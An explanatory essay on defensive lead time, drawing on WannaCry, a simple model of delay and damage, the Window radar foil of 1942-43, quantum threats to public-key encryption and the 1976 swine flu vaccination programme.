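# Defensive lead time: preparing for an offensive capability that is known to be coming

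## What lead time is and how it arises

Defensive lead time is the time between when defenders have good reason to expect a new means of attack and when attackers can use it. It often lasts days or weeks in computer security, but can last years in encryption, public health and civil defence. AI developers and governments now have to deal with it too, because a few companies can build models that are good at attacking software, and everyone else gets such models some months later.

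The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a short and well-documented case of lead time. On Friday 12 May, a program began locking the files on Windows computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). The program got in through a weakness that Microsoft had fixed on 14 March, 59 days earlier.

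### Flaw, exploit and patch

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers did not intend. The WannaCry flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers on a network. An attacker could run their own code on the machine by sending that part specially crafted messages, according to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that came with the fix.

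An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a software flaw. Writing one can take skill and time, even when the flaw is public. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines it is installed on.

The exploit in this case, EternalBlue, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the NSA had used it for five years before warning Microsoft, but not the public, that someone had stolen it. Microsoft then released a patch on 14 March 2017. Two days later US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, published a notice, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), urging users to install it. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent trusts the same advice on 17 March and again on 28 April.

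Between those two alerts, on 15 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The US Department of Justice described what happened next in a criminal complaint against the alleged North Korean creators of WannaCry. On 9 May the security company RiskSense released its own reconstruction of the exploit so that legitimate testers could check their clients' systems. WannaCry appeared three days later, probably with part of RiskSense's code in it.

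WannaCry was a worm that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file. Each infected computer searched its local network and random internet addresses for others with the flaw. Earlier versions, which appeared between February and April 2017, had locked files in nearly the same way but lacked the exploit. They could spread only with stolen login details, inside networks the attackers had already entered, and hit relatively few victims.

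### Four dates

Four dates are enough to describe a case like this one:

- The warning date is when defenders have good reason to expect the attack.
- Protection is available when someone has developed a defence that works, such as a patch or a vaccine.
- Protection is in use when the defender in question has actually put it in place.
- The arrival date is when attackers can use the capability, whether or not they do so at once.

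Lead time runs from the warning date to the arrival date. Preparation time is how long the defender needs to develop a protection and put it into use. If work starts on the warning date, the defender's margin is simply

margin = lead time − preparation time.

A negative margin is a period of exposure. If work starts ten days late, the margin shrinks by ten days.

Suppose a warning comes on day 0 and attackers have a working exploit on day 60. The figures below are invented, but the three kinds of defender are realistic.

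| Defender | Protection available | Protection in use | Margin with 60 days' lead time | Margin with 100 days' lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer with automatic updates | Day 20 | Day 22 | 38 days to spare | 78 days to spare |
| Hospital that tests every update before installing it | Day 20 | Day 80 | 20 days exposed | 20 days to spare |
| Medical scanner whose manufacturer must adapt the update | Day 150 | Day 180 | 120 days exposed | 80 days exposed |

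A lead time of 60 days is ample for the home computer but too short for the hospital, even though both can get the same patch on the same day. Another 40 days would make the hospital safe, but the scanner would still be open to attack for almost three months. The hospital would also be safe with the original 60 days if it cut its testing from 60 days to 40.

WannaCry's lead time depends on which attacker is considered. For a computer running Windows 7, the warning and the patch both came on 14 March. Anyone with enough skill could use the exploit from 15 April, which makes the lead time 32 days. If the worm's creators needed RiskSense's code, they had the capability only from 9 May, which makes it 56 days. The people who stole the exploit had it before either date. The National Audit Office found that most of the NHS devices WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed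 the patch in time.

Owners of older machines had no such chance, because Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and made its patch generally available only on the day of the attack (Microsoft, *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks*, 2017). By then the exploit had been publicly available for 27 days. Those owners could still have disconnected their machines from the network, though this would have been somewhat inconvenient.

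Few cases have all four dates on record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assembled public timelines for 3,758 software flaws with evidence of exploitation in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). They could date the public disclosure of 98% of the flaws but found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%, though many of the others may well have patches whose dates are missing from the public records. They could not find when the software's maker learned of any of the flaws, and normally only the organisation installing a patch knows when it did so. Preparation time is therefore hard to measure from public databases. Much of the detail about WannaCry comes from an audit and a criminal investigation.

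### Where lead time comes from

One source of lead time is secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw can report it privately to the software's maker, and the two can agree to keep it secret until a set date (an embargo) so that the maker can fix it first. The lead time ends early if somebody leaks the flaw or if somebody else finds it independently (rediscovery). Defenders may not notice that either has happened.

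Keeping a flaw secret does not guarantee that anyone prepares for its use. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, writes that the US government discovered the EternalBlue flaw some time before 2014. Critical American systems contained the vulnerable software, which stayed unpatched. The NSA considered telling Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), but kept using the exploit while it debated, so Microsoft, which could have written a patch, had no warning during those years.

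Lead time also arises when a technology is foreseeable but nobody has built it yet. The main example is a quantum computer powerful enough to break public-key encryption, in which each user has a public key and a private key that are mathematically linked. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so people who have never met can exchange secrets over an open network. Digital signatures use a similar pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Software companies sign their patches this way so that computers can tell genuine updates from forgeries.

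Both techniques are safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. With the methods in common use, that would take an ordinary computer impossibly long, but not a large enough quantum computer. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore chosen new algorithms that should be hard for both kinds of computer to break. Defenders know quite precisely what such a quantum computer could do, but not when Q-Day, the day one first does it, will come, or whether it will. NIST writes "if and when". Some of the danger comes before Q-Day, because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Ur Rehman (2026), in *NIST’s Andrew Regenscheid Explains the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gives this risk as a reason to begin the change at once.

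Sometimes the capability already exists, but few people can afford or obtain it, as is currently the case with advanced AI. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and users send it requests, so it can refuse a request, watch for misuse or shut out a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that they can also remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies.

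If only closed models can carry out a certain kind of attack, their developers have some control over who can attempt it. That control weakens with time because, as Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the best models cost more and more to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner calls the interval before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer".

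Lead time in a single case can come from more than one source. Until March 2017, secrecy limited attacks through the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. The patch released that month made the flaw public, but most attackers had no exploit for it for another month.

### What defenders can do with it

Repair, such as installing a patch, removes a particular weakness and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. It is often the quickest use of lead time, but somebody must first know exactly where the weakness is.

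Replacement means removing a whole component because its design can no longer be trusted. Nobody can patch today's public-key encryption against quantum computers, so organisations have to find where they use it and then install different algorithms. NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* includes work on tools that inventory the encryption in hardware, software and services. The NHS had a smaller replacement job before WannaCry. In 2014 the government told trusts that they needed "robust plans" to move off Windows XP, with temporary help available until April 2015. On the day of the attack, about 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran XP. Some of these were devices such as MRI scanners with XP built in, which the trusts could not update themselves.

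Stockpiling means acquiring countermeasures and holding them until an attack comes. In this field, a countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, test or piece of protective equipment for use against a biological, chemical or radiological threat. The buyer needs a fair idea of the threat, since a vaccine against one disease may do nothing against another, though this matters less for masks and gloves, which are less specific to one threat.

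Defenders who do not know what form an attack will take can still prepare to respond by training people, setting up disease monitoring, rehearsing plans and maintaining factories that can switch to a new product. Toner's suggestions include production capacity for scaling up vaccines or treatments quickly, and plans for economic recovery after a major cyberattack. The NHS was also poorly prepared to respond. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, and on 12 May it was not clear at first who was in charge. Of the 80 trusts that WannaCry disrupted, 46 did not report themselves as infected, although a few of their devices may have been. Some of these trusts had shut down their email and other systems because no central advice reached them in time.

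Lead time does not prepare defenders by itself. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that even when AI companies give their strongest models to selected defenders first, someone still has to decide which organisations need help most, turn the models into tools that a hospital or water company can run, and get the tools to them.

### The cases ahead

Software provides three cases. The first is the private handling of flaws, which depends on whether several companies, some of them competitors, can keep a secret until the repair is ready. The second is public warnings, where the difficulty is telling millions of users to act without telling attackers what to do. The third is patching, where records show how much time defenders lose after a patch is available.

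Replacing public-key encryption tests whether organisations will do slow, expensive work to defend against a quantum computer when nobody knows when it will arrive. The difficulty with stockpiles of vaccines, drugs and protective equipment is to keep paying for supplies that may never be needed. Vaccine platforms are reusable methods of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the pathogen changes. They test how much of the work can be finished before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Cold War civil defence is the extreme case, because governments had years of warning about nuclear weapons but it was doubtful whether any affordable preparation would be enough.

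The AI cases are still under way. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models quantify the lead time. Staged access, in which selected defenders receive a capable model before its wide release, tests whether a few organisations can use that time to protect many others. Preparations for AI-assisted biological attacks test whether public-health measures, some of which take years to put in place, can be ready before AI gives more people the means to carry out such an attack.

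## When delay helps defenders more than attackers

The margin between lead time and preparation time describes a single defender. Most attacks threaten many defenders, who prepare at different speeds, so extra lead time usually reduces the number exposed without making everyone safe. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much extra lead time can help.

### A model of delay

Suppose defenders start work in month 0, and that in each month the same fraction of the remaining unprotected targets gains protection. After t months the unprotected share is

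exp(−t/τ).

Here τ (tau) is a number of months that measures how slow the defenders are. After τ months, 37% of targets still lack protection. Attacks begin in month T and continue from then on, doing damage in proportion to the unprotected share. Adding up all the damage after month T gives

total damage = k·τ·exp(−T/τ),

where k is the damage attackers would do each month if no target had any protection.

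Postponing the attacks by six months multiplies this total by exp(−6/τ). Damage falls by 39% for fast defenders, with a τ of 12 months, but by only about 10% for slow defenders, with a τ of 60 months. The slow defenders still avoid slightly more damage in absolute terms, because their total was much larger to begin with. If attacks would otherwise have begun at once, the delay prevents the equivalent of 5.7 months of damage at the full rate for slow defenders and 4.7 months for fast ones. After the delay, the slow defenders suffer another 54 months' worth, compared with 7 for the fast ones.

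The benefit of delay depends on when defenders start work. If they do nothing until the first attack, every target is still unprotected in month T, and the total is k·τ however long the delay was, so they suffer the same damage later.

Attackers can use the time too. Let their strength grow at a rate g per month until they attack, so that they do exp(gT) times as much damage as they would have done in month 0. The total becomes

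k·τ·exp(gT)·exp(−T/τ) = k·τ·exp((g − 1/τ)·T).

Delay helps only if defenders close gaps faster than attackers gain strength, which means g must be less than 1/τ. That limit on g is about 8% a month when τ is 12 months, but under 2% when τ is 60 months.

| Effect of a six-month delay on total damage | Attackers gain nothing | Attackers gain 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 12 months, work starts at the warning | 39% less | 18% less |
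| τ = 60 months, work starts at the warning | 10% less | 22% more |
| Any τ, work starts at the first attack | No change | 35% more |

The rate g should include only the strength attackers gain because of the delay, such as weapons they stockpile while they wait. Strength they would have gained by the same date anyway is not a reason to avoid delay.

If the technology is also useful, delaying it forgoes a benefit of b per month. When attackers gain nothing from the time, one more month of delay prevents damage of roughly k times the unprotected share, so waiting is worthwhile until that share falls to b/k. If unhindered attacks would cause £100 million of damage a month (k) and the technology would bring in £50 million a month (b), the delay should end when half the targets are protected. That takes about 8 months if τ is 12 and 42 months if τ is 60. If b is larger than k, delay is not worthwhile.

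### The conditions

The model suggests five things to check before counting on a delay:

- Defenders know what to prepare for. Work on the wrong protection leaves the unprotected share where it was.
- A protection exists, or someone can make one. For a target that nobody can protect, such as a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, delay merely postpones the damage.
- Defenders act before the harm. For encryption this is stricter than it sounds, since Mosca's inequality also counts the years for which today's data must stay secret.
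- Attackers gain less from the time than defenders do. This can fail because of the defences themselves, if an opponent answers them by building more weapons.
- The secret holds, where the delay depends on one. Rediscovery of a hidden flaw, for instance, brings T forward.

The fourth condition is often hard to meet. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than defending everything. The condition is also hard to judge for a whole field. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, considers how AI might change each, and concludes that there is no single answer. Estimates of g and τ therefore only make sense for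 a particular kind of attack on a particular group of targets.

### When both sides keep investing

The model treats g and τ as constants, but the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders over time. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the relative ease of attack and defence changes when both sides put in more effort. In the two cases they model in detail, ground invasions and the search for software flaws, extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

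The software case concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, and defenders independently find D. Each flaw the attackers find has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defenders missed, so the attackers can expect

A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. Take a program with 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds one flaw, the attackers can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, they can expect 2.5. At nine each the number is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later, the defenders have found nearly all of them.

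If the search for flaws continues month after month, a short delay could be worse than none, and a long one could be much better. This goes a little beyond what Garfinkel and Dafoe show, since their model has only one round and they did not explore several rounds in depth. The model also favors defenders because it counts a flaw as closed once they have found it, whereas WannaCry spread through a flaw that already had a patch.

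The pattern also requires that defenders can eventually cover everything. Missile defence is probably an exception. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 10, one missile gets through on average, and if both have 100, ten do. The ship cannot surround itself with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Delay therefore favours the attacker if missiles and interceptors are built at the same rate.

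Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply their reasoning to software that searches for flaws automatically. Better tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, which could help attackers for a while. But if both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave open which side gains in the short run, but in the long run defenders should win if they can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

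### Whether defenders need what is being withheld

Delay often means withholding something that defenders may need too. This was the main dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to write fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, on the grounds that defenders needed to study such models. Both teams borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish a flaw once the embargo ends.

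Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether those arguments carry over. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published ("counterfactual possession") and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. For defenders, the important questions are whether a good solution exists and how much it costs to spread.

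Software does well on both. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can spread through automatic updates. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The design of a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it helps an attacker make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

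These questions correspond closely to the model's quantities. The cost of spreading a solution largely determines τ. Counterfactual possession determines whether anyone can change T by keeping quiet.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people will keep recognising each other by voice. But this conclusion depends on the kind of AI they had in mind. A model that finds software flaws threatens systems that programmers can patch, so by their criteria defenders have much more to gain from access to it.

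### Complacency and lack of practice

Another objection is that delay makes defenders less prepared. People who hear repeated warnings about an attack that does not come may stop preparing, and those who have never faced an attack get no practice. Both worries have some support from the NHS, which before WannaCry was slow to retire Windows XP and had never rehearsed its cyberattack plan locally. In the model, a six-month delay doesn't help defenders if it leads them to start six months later.

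Grover, a model that generates news articles, offers some evidence that defenders benefit from practice against new attacks. Its developers also built a detector for machine-written articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got past it were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Defenders who practice only against past attacks may be unprepared for new ones.

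One reply is that defenders can get practice without general publication. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could circulate some tools only among themselves, and note that the defenders are sometimes large companies such as Facebook, which can build much of the same technology themselves. This answers the objection for Facebook but doesn't help a hospital much. More organizations can hold rehearsals. A local exercise before WannaCry would probably have revealed that nobody was sure who was in charge. The objection is a good reason to give a delay a fixed end and a list of work to finish by then, but it justifies refusing the delay altogether only if defenders are unlikely to do that work.

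### Developing the protection first

Another option is to speed up the protection rather than hold back the threat. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) proposes that governments, funders and companies consider the order in which technologies arrive. They might delay or halt a technology that increases risk, and advance others that reduce it. The paper's precedent is low-emission energy, which governments have deliberately brought forward to limit climate change.

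An earlier summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as when a developer trains an AI model to refuse requests for malicious code. Defensive technologies protect against it without changing it, as a vaccine does. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

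In the model, faster protection can reduce damage more than delay does. Suppose τ is 60 months and attacks will begin in month 24. Postponing them by six months reduces damage by about 10%. Halving τ to 30 months instead reduces it by two-thirds. Defenders would have to postpone the attacks by five and a half years to get the same reduction from delay alone.

This approach requires foresight and some control over timing, and Sandbrink et al. claim only that both are sometimes available. Rivalry can take away that control. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind in a risky technology refrains from using it until it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. The approach is easier to apply to protective work, because a government can pay for vaccines or better software without anyone else's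 agreement. Protective work may still be worth doing after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

### Window, the foil that both sides held back

Early in 1942, British researchers worked out a cheap way to confuse radar, which locates aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. An aircraft would drop bundles of aluminium-coated paper strips, which the British called Window, and the strips would produce echoes like those of other aircraft. They worked best when cut to half the radar's wavelength. Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed guns, searchlights and, for a time, night fighters, used a wavelength of about 60 centimetres, so the strips were about 30 centimetres long.

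Arthur Harris, the head of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, wanted to use Window to protect bomber crews over Germany. But it would also work against British radar, and the Germans would soon have millions of samples on the ground. Fighter Command, which defended Britain against bombers, objected, and the War Cabinet agreed. Jack Furner, a wartime bomber navigator, recalls in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) that the doubters included Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison. There was also a shortage of machinery for making the strips and difficulty in getting aluminium, according to Harris's memoir, which is excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*.

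Britain was therefore trying to gain lead time. It knew exactly what to prepare for, and it needed a radar that could distinguish aircraft from foil. But it was wrong to think that withholding Window kept the idea from German scientists. Germany had already thought of the foil and had held back for fear that Britain would copy it, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Both sides delayed using foil because each feared the other's reply.

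By the summer of 1943 the balance of risks had changed. Fighter Command had evidence that a revised version of its airborne radar could cope. Most German bombers were in Russia, while Britain was sending far more bombers to Germany than a year before. The invasion of Sicily caused one more postponement, but on 15 July the government gave permission.

Crews first dropped Window on the night of 24 July, over Hamburg, at a rate of one bundle a minute from each aircraft. The historian Alfred Price calculated that the force of more than 700 bombers would have looked like 11,000. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and German controllers could not direct their fighters. Bomber Command had been losing about 5% of its aircraft on a typical raid. That night it lost 12, or 1.5%, and on the next two Hamburg raids it lost 17 and 27. At the old rate, it would have lost about 112 bombers over three raids of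 about 750 aircraft, instead of 56, so Window probably saved nearly 400 airmen in under a week. The bombing of Hamburg killed more than 40,000 civilians.

Harris believed that using Window from the first months of 1943 would have saved "hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives". At the rate Window saved aircraft over Hamburg, saving 200 would have taken about 8,000 flights, or eleven raids of the same size. That is plausible over several months, but only if the advantage had lasted that long, and it did not. German operators learned to tell drifting foil from moving aircraft, and controllers gave their fighters more freedom to hunt for the bombers. In August, 40 of about 600 bombers failed to return from Peenemünde. Over Berlin, between November and March, Bomber Command lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 flights, or 6%. The RAF's *Air Power Review* describes the losses of early 1944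 as unprecedented. They might well have been higher without Window, but its first effect was brief, and using it earlier might mainly have brought that effect about sooner.

Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, thought the British timing was exactly right. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he believed after the war that German industry could probably have answered an earlier introduction with large numbers of radar sets immune to the foil. By July 1943 the V-2 rocket and other work had used up German industry's capacity. Kammhuber was speaking with hindsight, and Harris had his own campaign to defend, so neither is a neutral witness. Harris's "hundreds" is best taken as an upper estimate of the aircraft lost because of the wait.

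Germany had known about the foil for perhaps a year before the bombing of Hamburg. By holding the foil back, it had gained time to prepare, but it did not use that time well, and its air defences still depended on radar that the foil could blind.

Britain coped better with foil than Germany had. German bombers first dropped it over Britain on the night of 7 October 1943, about eleven weeks after Hamburg, and used it again in raids on London early in 1944. British fighters often found the bombers anyway. Newer radar helped, but Germany also had few bombers left to send, so the delay had helped Britain partly because the attacker had become weaker. The preparations did not protect the Allies everywhere. On 2 December 1943, German foil deceived Allied radar during a successful raid on the Italian port of Bari.

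## Knowing what is coming and when

British researchers tested Window on their own radar, so in 1942 they knew that it worked and that Germany could copy it at once. Most warnings are less clear. Defenders may learn that an attack is possible in principle decades before anyone can carry it out, and they may never learn exactly when attackers will be ready. The warning date depends partly on how much evidence defenders want before they act, so for Q-Day it could be 1994 or almost any year since.

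### From a proof to a machine

RSA is a widely used form of public-key encryption. Each public key includes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a quantum computer could use to find them.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) sets out the arithmetic of factoring a number from a period. For example, 15 can be factored using the number 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. The number below it, 48, shares the prime factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the other prime factor, 5.

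Finding the period is the only hard step. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. The best known attack using an ordinary computer uses a different method and still needs about 2^112 operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A quantum computer can work on a combination of a vast number of powers at once and extract the period from the result.

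In 1994 many people doubted that a quantum computer could ever work, because even slight disturbances spoil a quantum state. In 1995 and 1996 researchers showed how to correct the resulting errors, provided that the hardware makes few enough of them (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*). After that, the main uncertainty was how large a machine the attack would need and how soon anyone could build it.

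The size depends on two kinds of qubit, the basic unit of quantum information. A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits, often hundreds, that the machine checks and corrects continually so that together they store one qubit reliably. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, according to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), but a machine without error correction can carry out only thousands before it fails.

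### How the estimates fell

A 2009 estimate was that breaking RSA-2048 would take 6.5 billion physical qubits. Ten years later, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million qubits could do it in eight hours, though they called their results ballpark figures. They assumed that one basic operation in 1,000 goes wrong and that each round of error correction takes a microsecond.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same assumptions and reduced the number of physical qubits needed twentyfold. The design has about 1,400 logical qubits. Most of the time, 1,280 of them are idle and need 430 physical qubits each, while the 131 in active use need 1,352 each. Processing takes another 170,000 physical qubits, which brings the total to just under 900,000.

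The smaller machine is slower. The attack needs about nine attempts of 12 hours each, or about five days in all. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 6 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the new one, so Gidney mostly gave up speed to reduce size. The new design still brings Q-Day closer, because an attacker can usually wait five days but nobody can yet build a machine with 20 million qubits.

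Much of the reduction came from mathematics, and anyone following only the hardware would have missed it. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take at least 2,048 logical qubits, until Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way in 2024 to do it with little more than half as many.

In March 2026 Google researchers published estimates for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method, which protects web traffic, software updates and Bitcoin. Its keys are much shorter than RSA's, so a smaller machine can break them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit key would take 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, built from fewer than 500,000 physical ones. The 1,450-qubit version needs 70 million of the slow operations that account for most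 of the running time, which would take about 18 minutes at 15 microseconds each.

Other designs need far fewer qubits but assume different hardware. Cain and colleagues use movable atoms, which allow more efficient error correction, but each round of correction takes a thousand times as long. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, use "cat qubits", which strongly resist one of the two main types of error. Their main design requires a cat qubit to go about 100 years without that error, far longer than anyone has measured. If a cat qubit went only an hour without it, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits, twice as many as in the main design.

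| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed error rate | One round of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
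| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days | 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 0.05%, one type of error only | 1 microsecond |

Only the first two rows measure progress on the same problem with the same hardware.

### How far the hardware has come

The best machines of 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about 100 logical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). Google's attack needs about 400 times as many physical qubits, but only 12 times as many logical ones.

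The second comparison is too encouraging, because logical qubits differ greatly in quality. The company Infleqtion made 30 of them from 80 atoms, but Ivezic (*Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, 2026) explains that its code only detects errors. A long calculation has to correct them as it runs. Gidney's design allows each logical qubit about one error in 10^15 rounds. In November, Hughes (*A new record in quantum error correction*, 2026) reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, a machine built by the company Quantinuum. Even if the two figures measure the same thing, the Helios rate is 5 billion times what Gidney's design allows.

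Still, the hardware is improving quickly. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that researchers this autumn used 70 logical qubits to complete a calculation in 15 minutes that would have taken supercomputers years. Physicists have also trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, though they did not compute with them.

It is hard to predict a date from any of this. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome successive obstacles, so they doubt that small demonstrations will give much warning. If a team solves every problem of scale before it breaks a 32-bit key, it may break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an easier codebreaking problem as an early milestone. In their design, solving it takes about 30% as many qubits as breaking RSA-2048, so it would give some warning if whoever solved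 it announced it.

### What the experts expect

In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for Canada's Global Risk Institute. They asked how likely someone was to build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The average estimate was 28–49% for the next 10 years and 51–70% for the next 15.

Those ranges do not show how far the experts disagree. Each expert chose a band of probabilities, such as 30% to 70%. The lower figure is the average if every answer counts as the bottom of its band, and the higher figure is the average if it counts as the top. The answers themselves varied much more, judging by the counts in Ivezic (2026), in a review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. For the 10-year question they work out as follows:

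| Chance within 10 years | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| More than 70% | 6 |

With only 26 experts, one who moves from the 30–70% band to the one above raises the lower average by 1.5 points. The previous year, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported 19–34% from 32 experts. The rise since then may therefore be partly due to who answered. None of the 26 was based in China. Mosca and Piani's company, evolutionQ, sells protection against quantum computers, an interest declared in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024). The latest survey also closed before Google published its elliptic-curve estimate, and it asked only about RSA, which is probably harder to break.

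### The pandemic that did not come

In early 1976 flu killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a virus of a type usually found in pigs and related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, so it could pass between people. A pandemic also seemed nearly due. Two insiders, Sencer and Millar, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had noted that flu pandemics came every 11 years.

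In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Clinics started on 1 October and vaccinated over 45 million people, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. But the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, among vaccinated people. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because there was no pandemic to justify even a small risk.

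The vaccine was associated with about ten extra cases per million people, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, or roughly 450 in all. The same paper gives a usual death rate of 3–10% for the syndrome, which would mean 14 to 45 deaths. About 90 people would still have been unable to walk after six months.

### When to act on an uncertain warning

The outcome does not settle whether officials were wrong to start. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss that preparation would avoid and C the cost of preparing. Defenders who prepare pay C whatever happens. Those who do not will lose an extra L with probability p, or pL on average. Preparing is therefore worthwhile if

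p × L > C.

A company that could avoid a £100 million loss by spending £10 million should do so if the chance of the loss is above 10%. Both of the survey's 10-year averages, 28% and 49%, are well above that, so the company should spend the money whichever is nearer the truth. The decision would change if the seven most doubtful experts were right.

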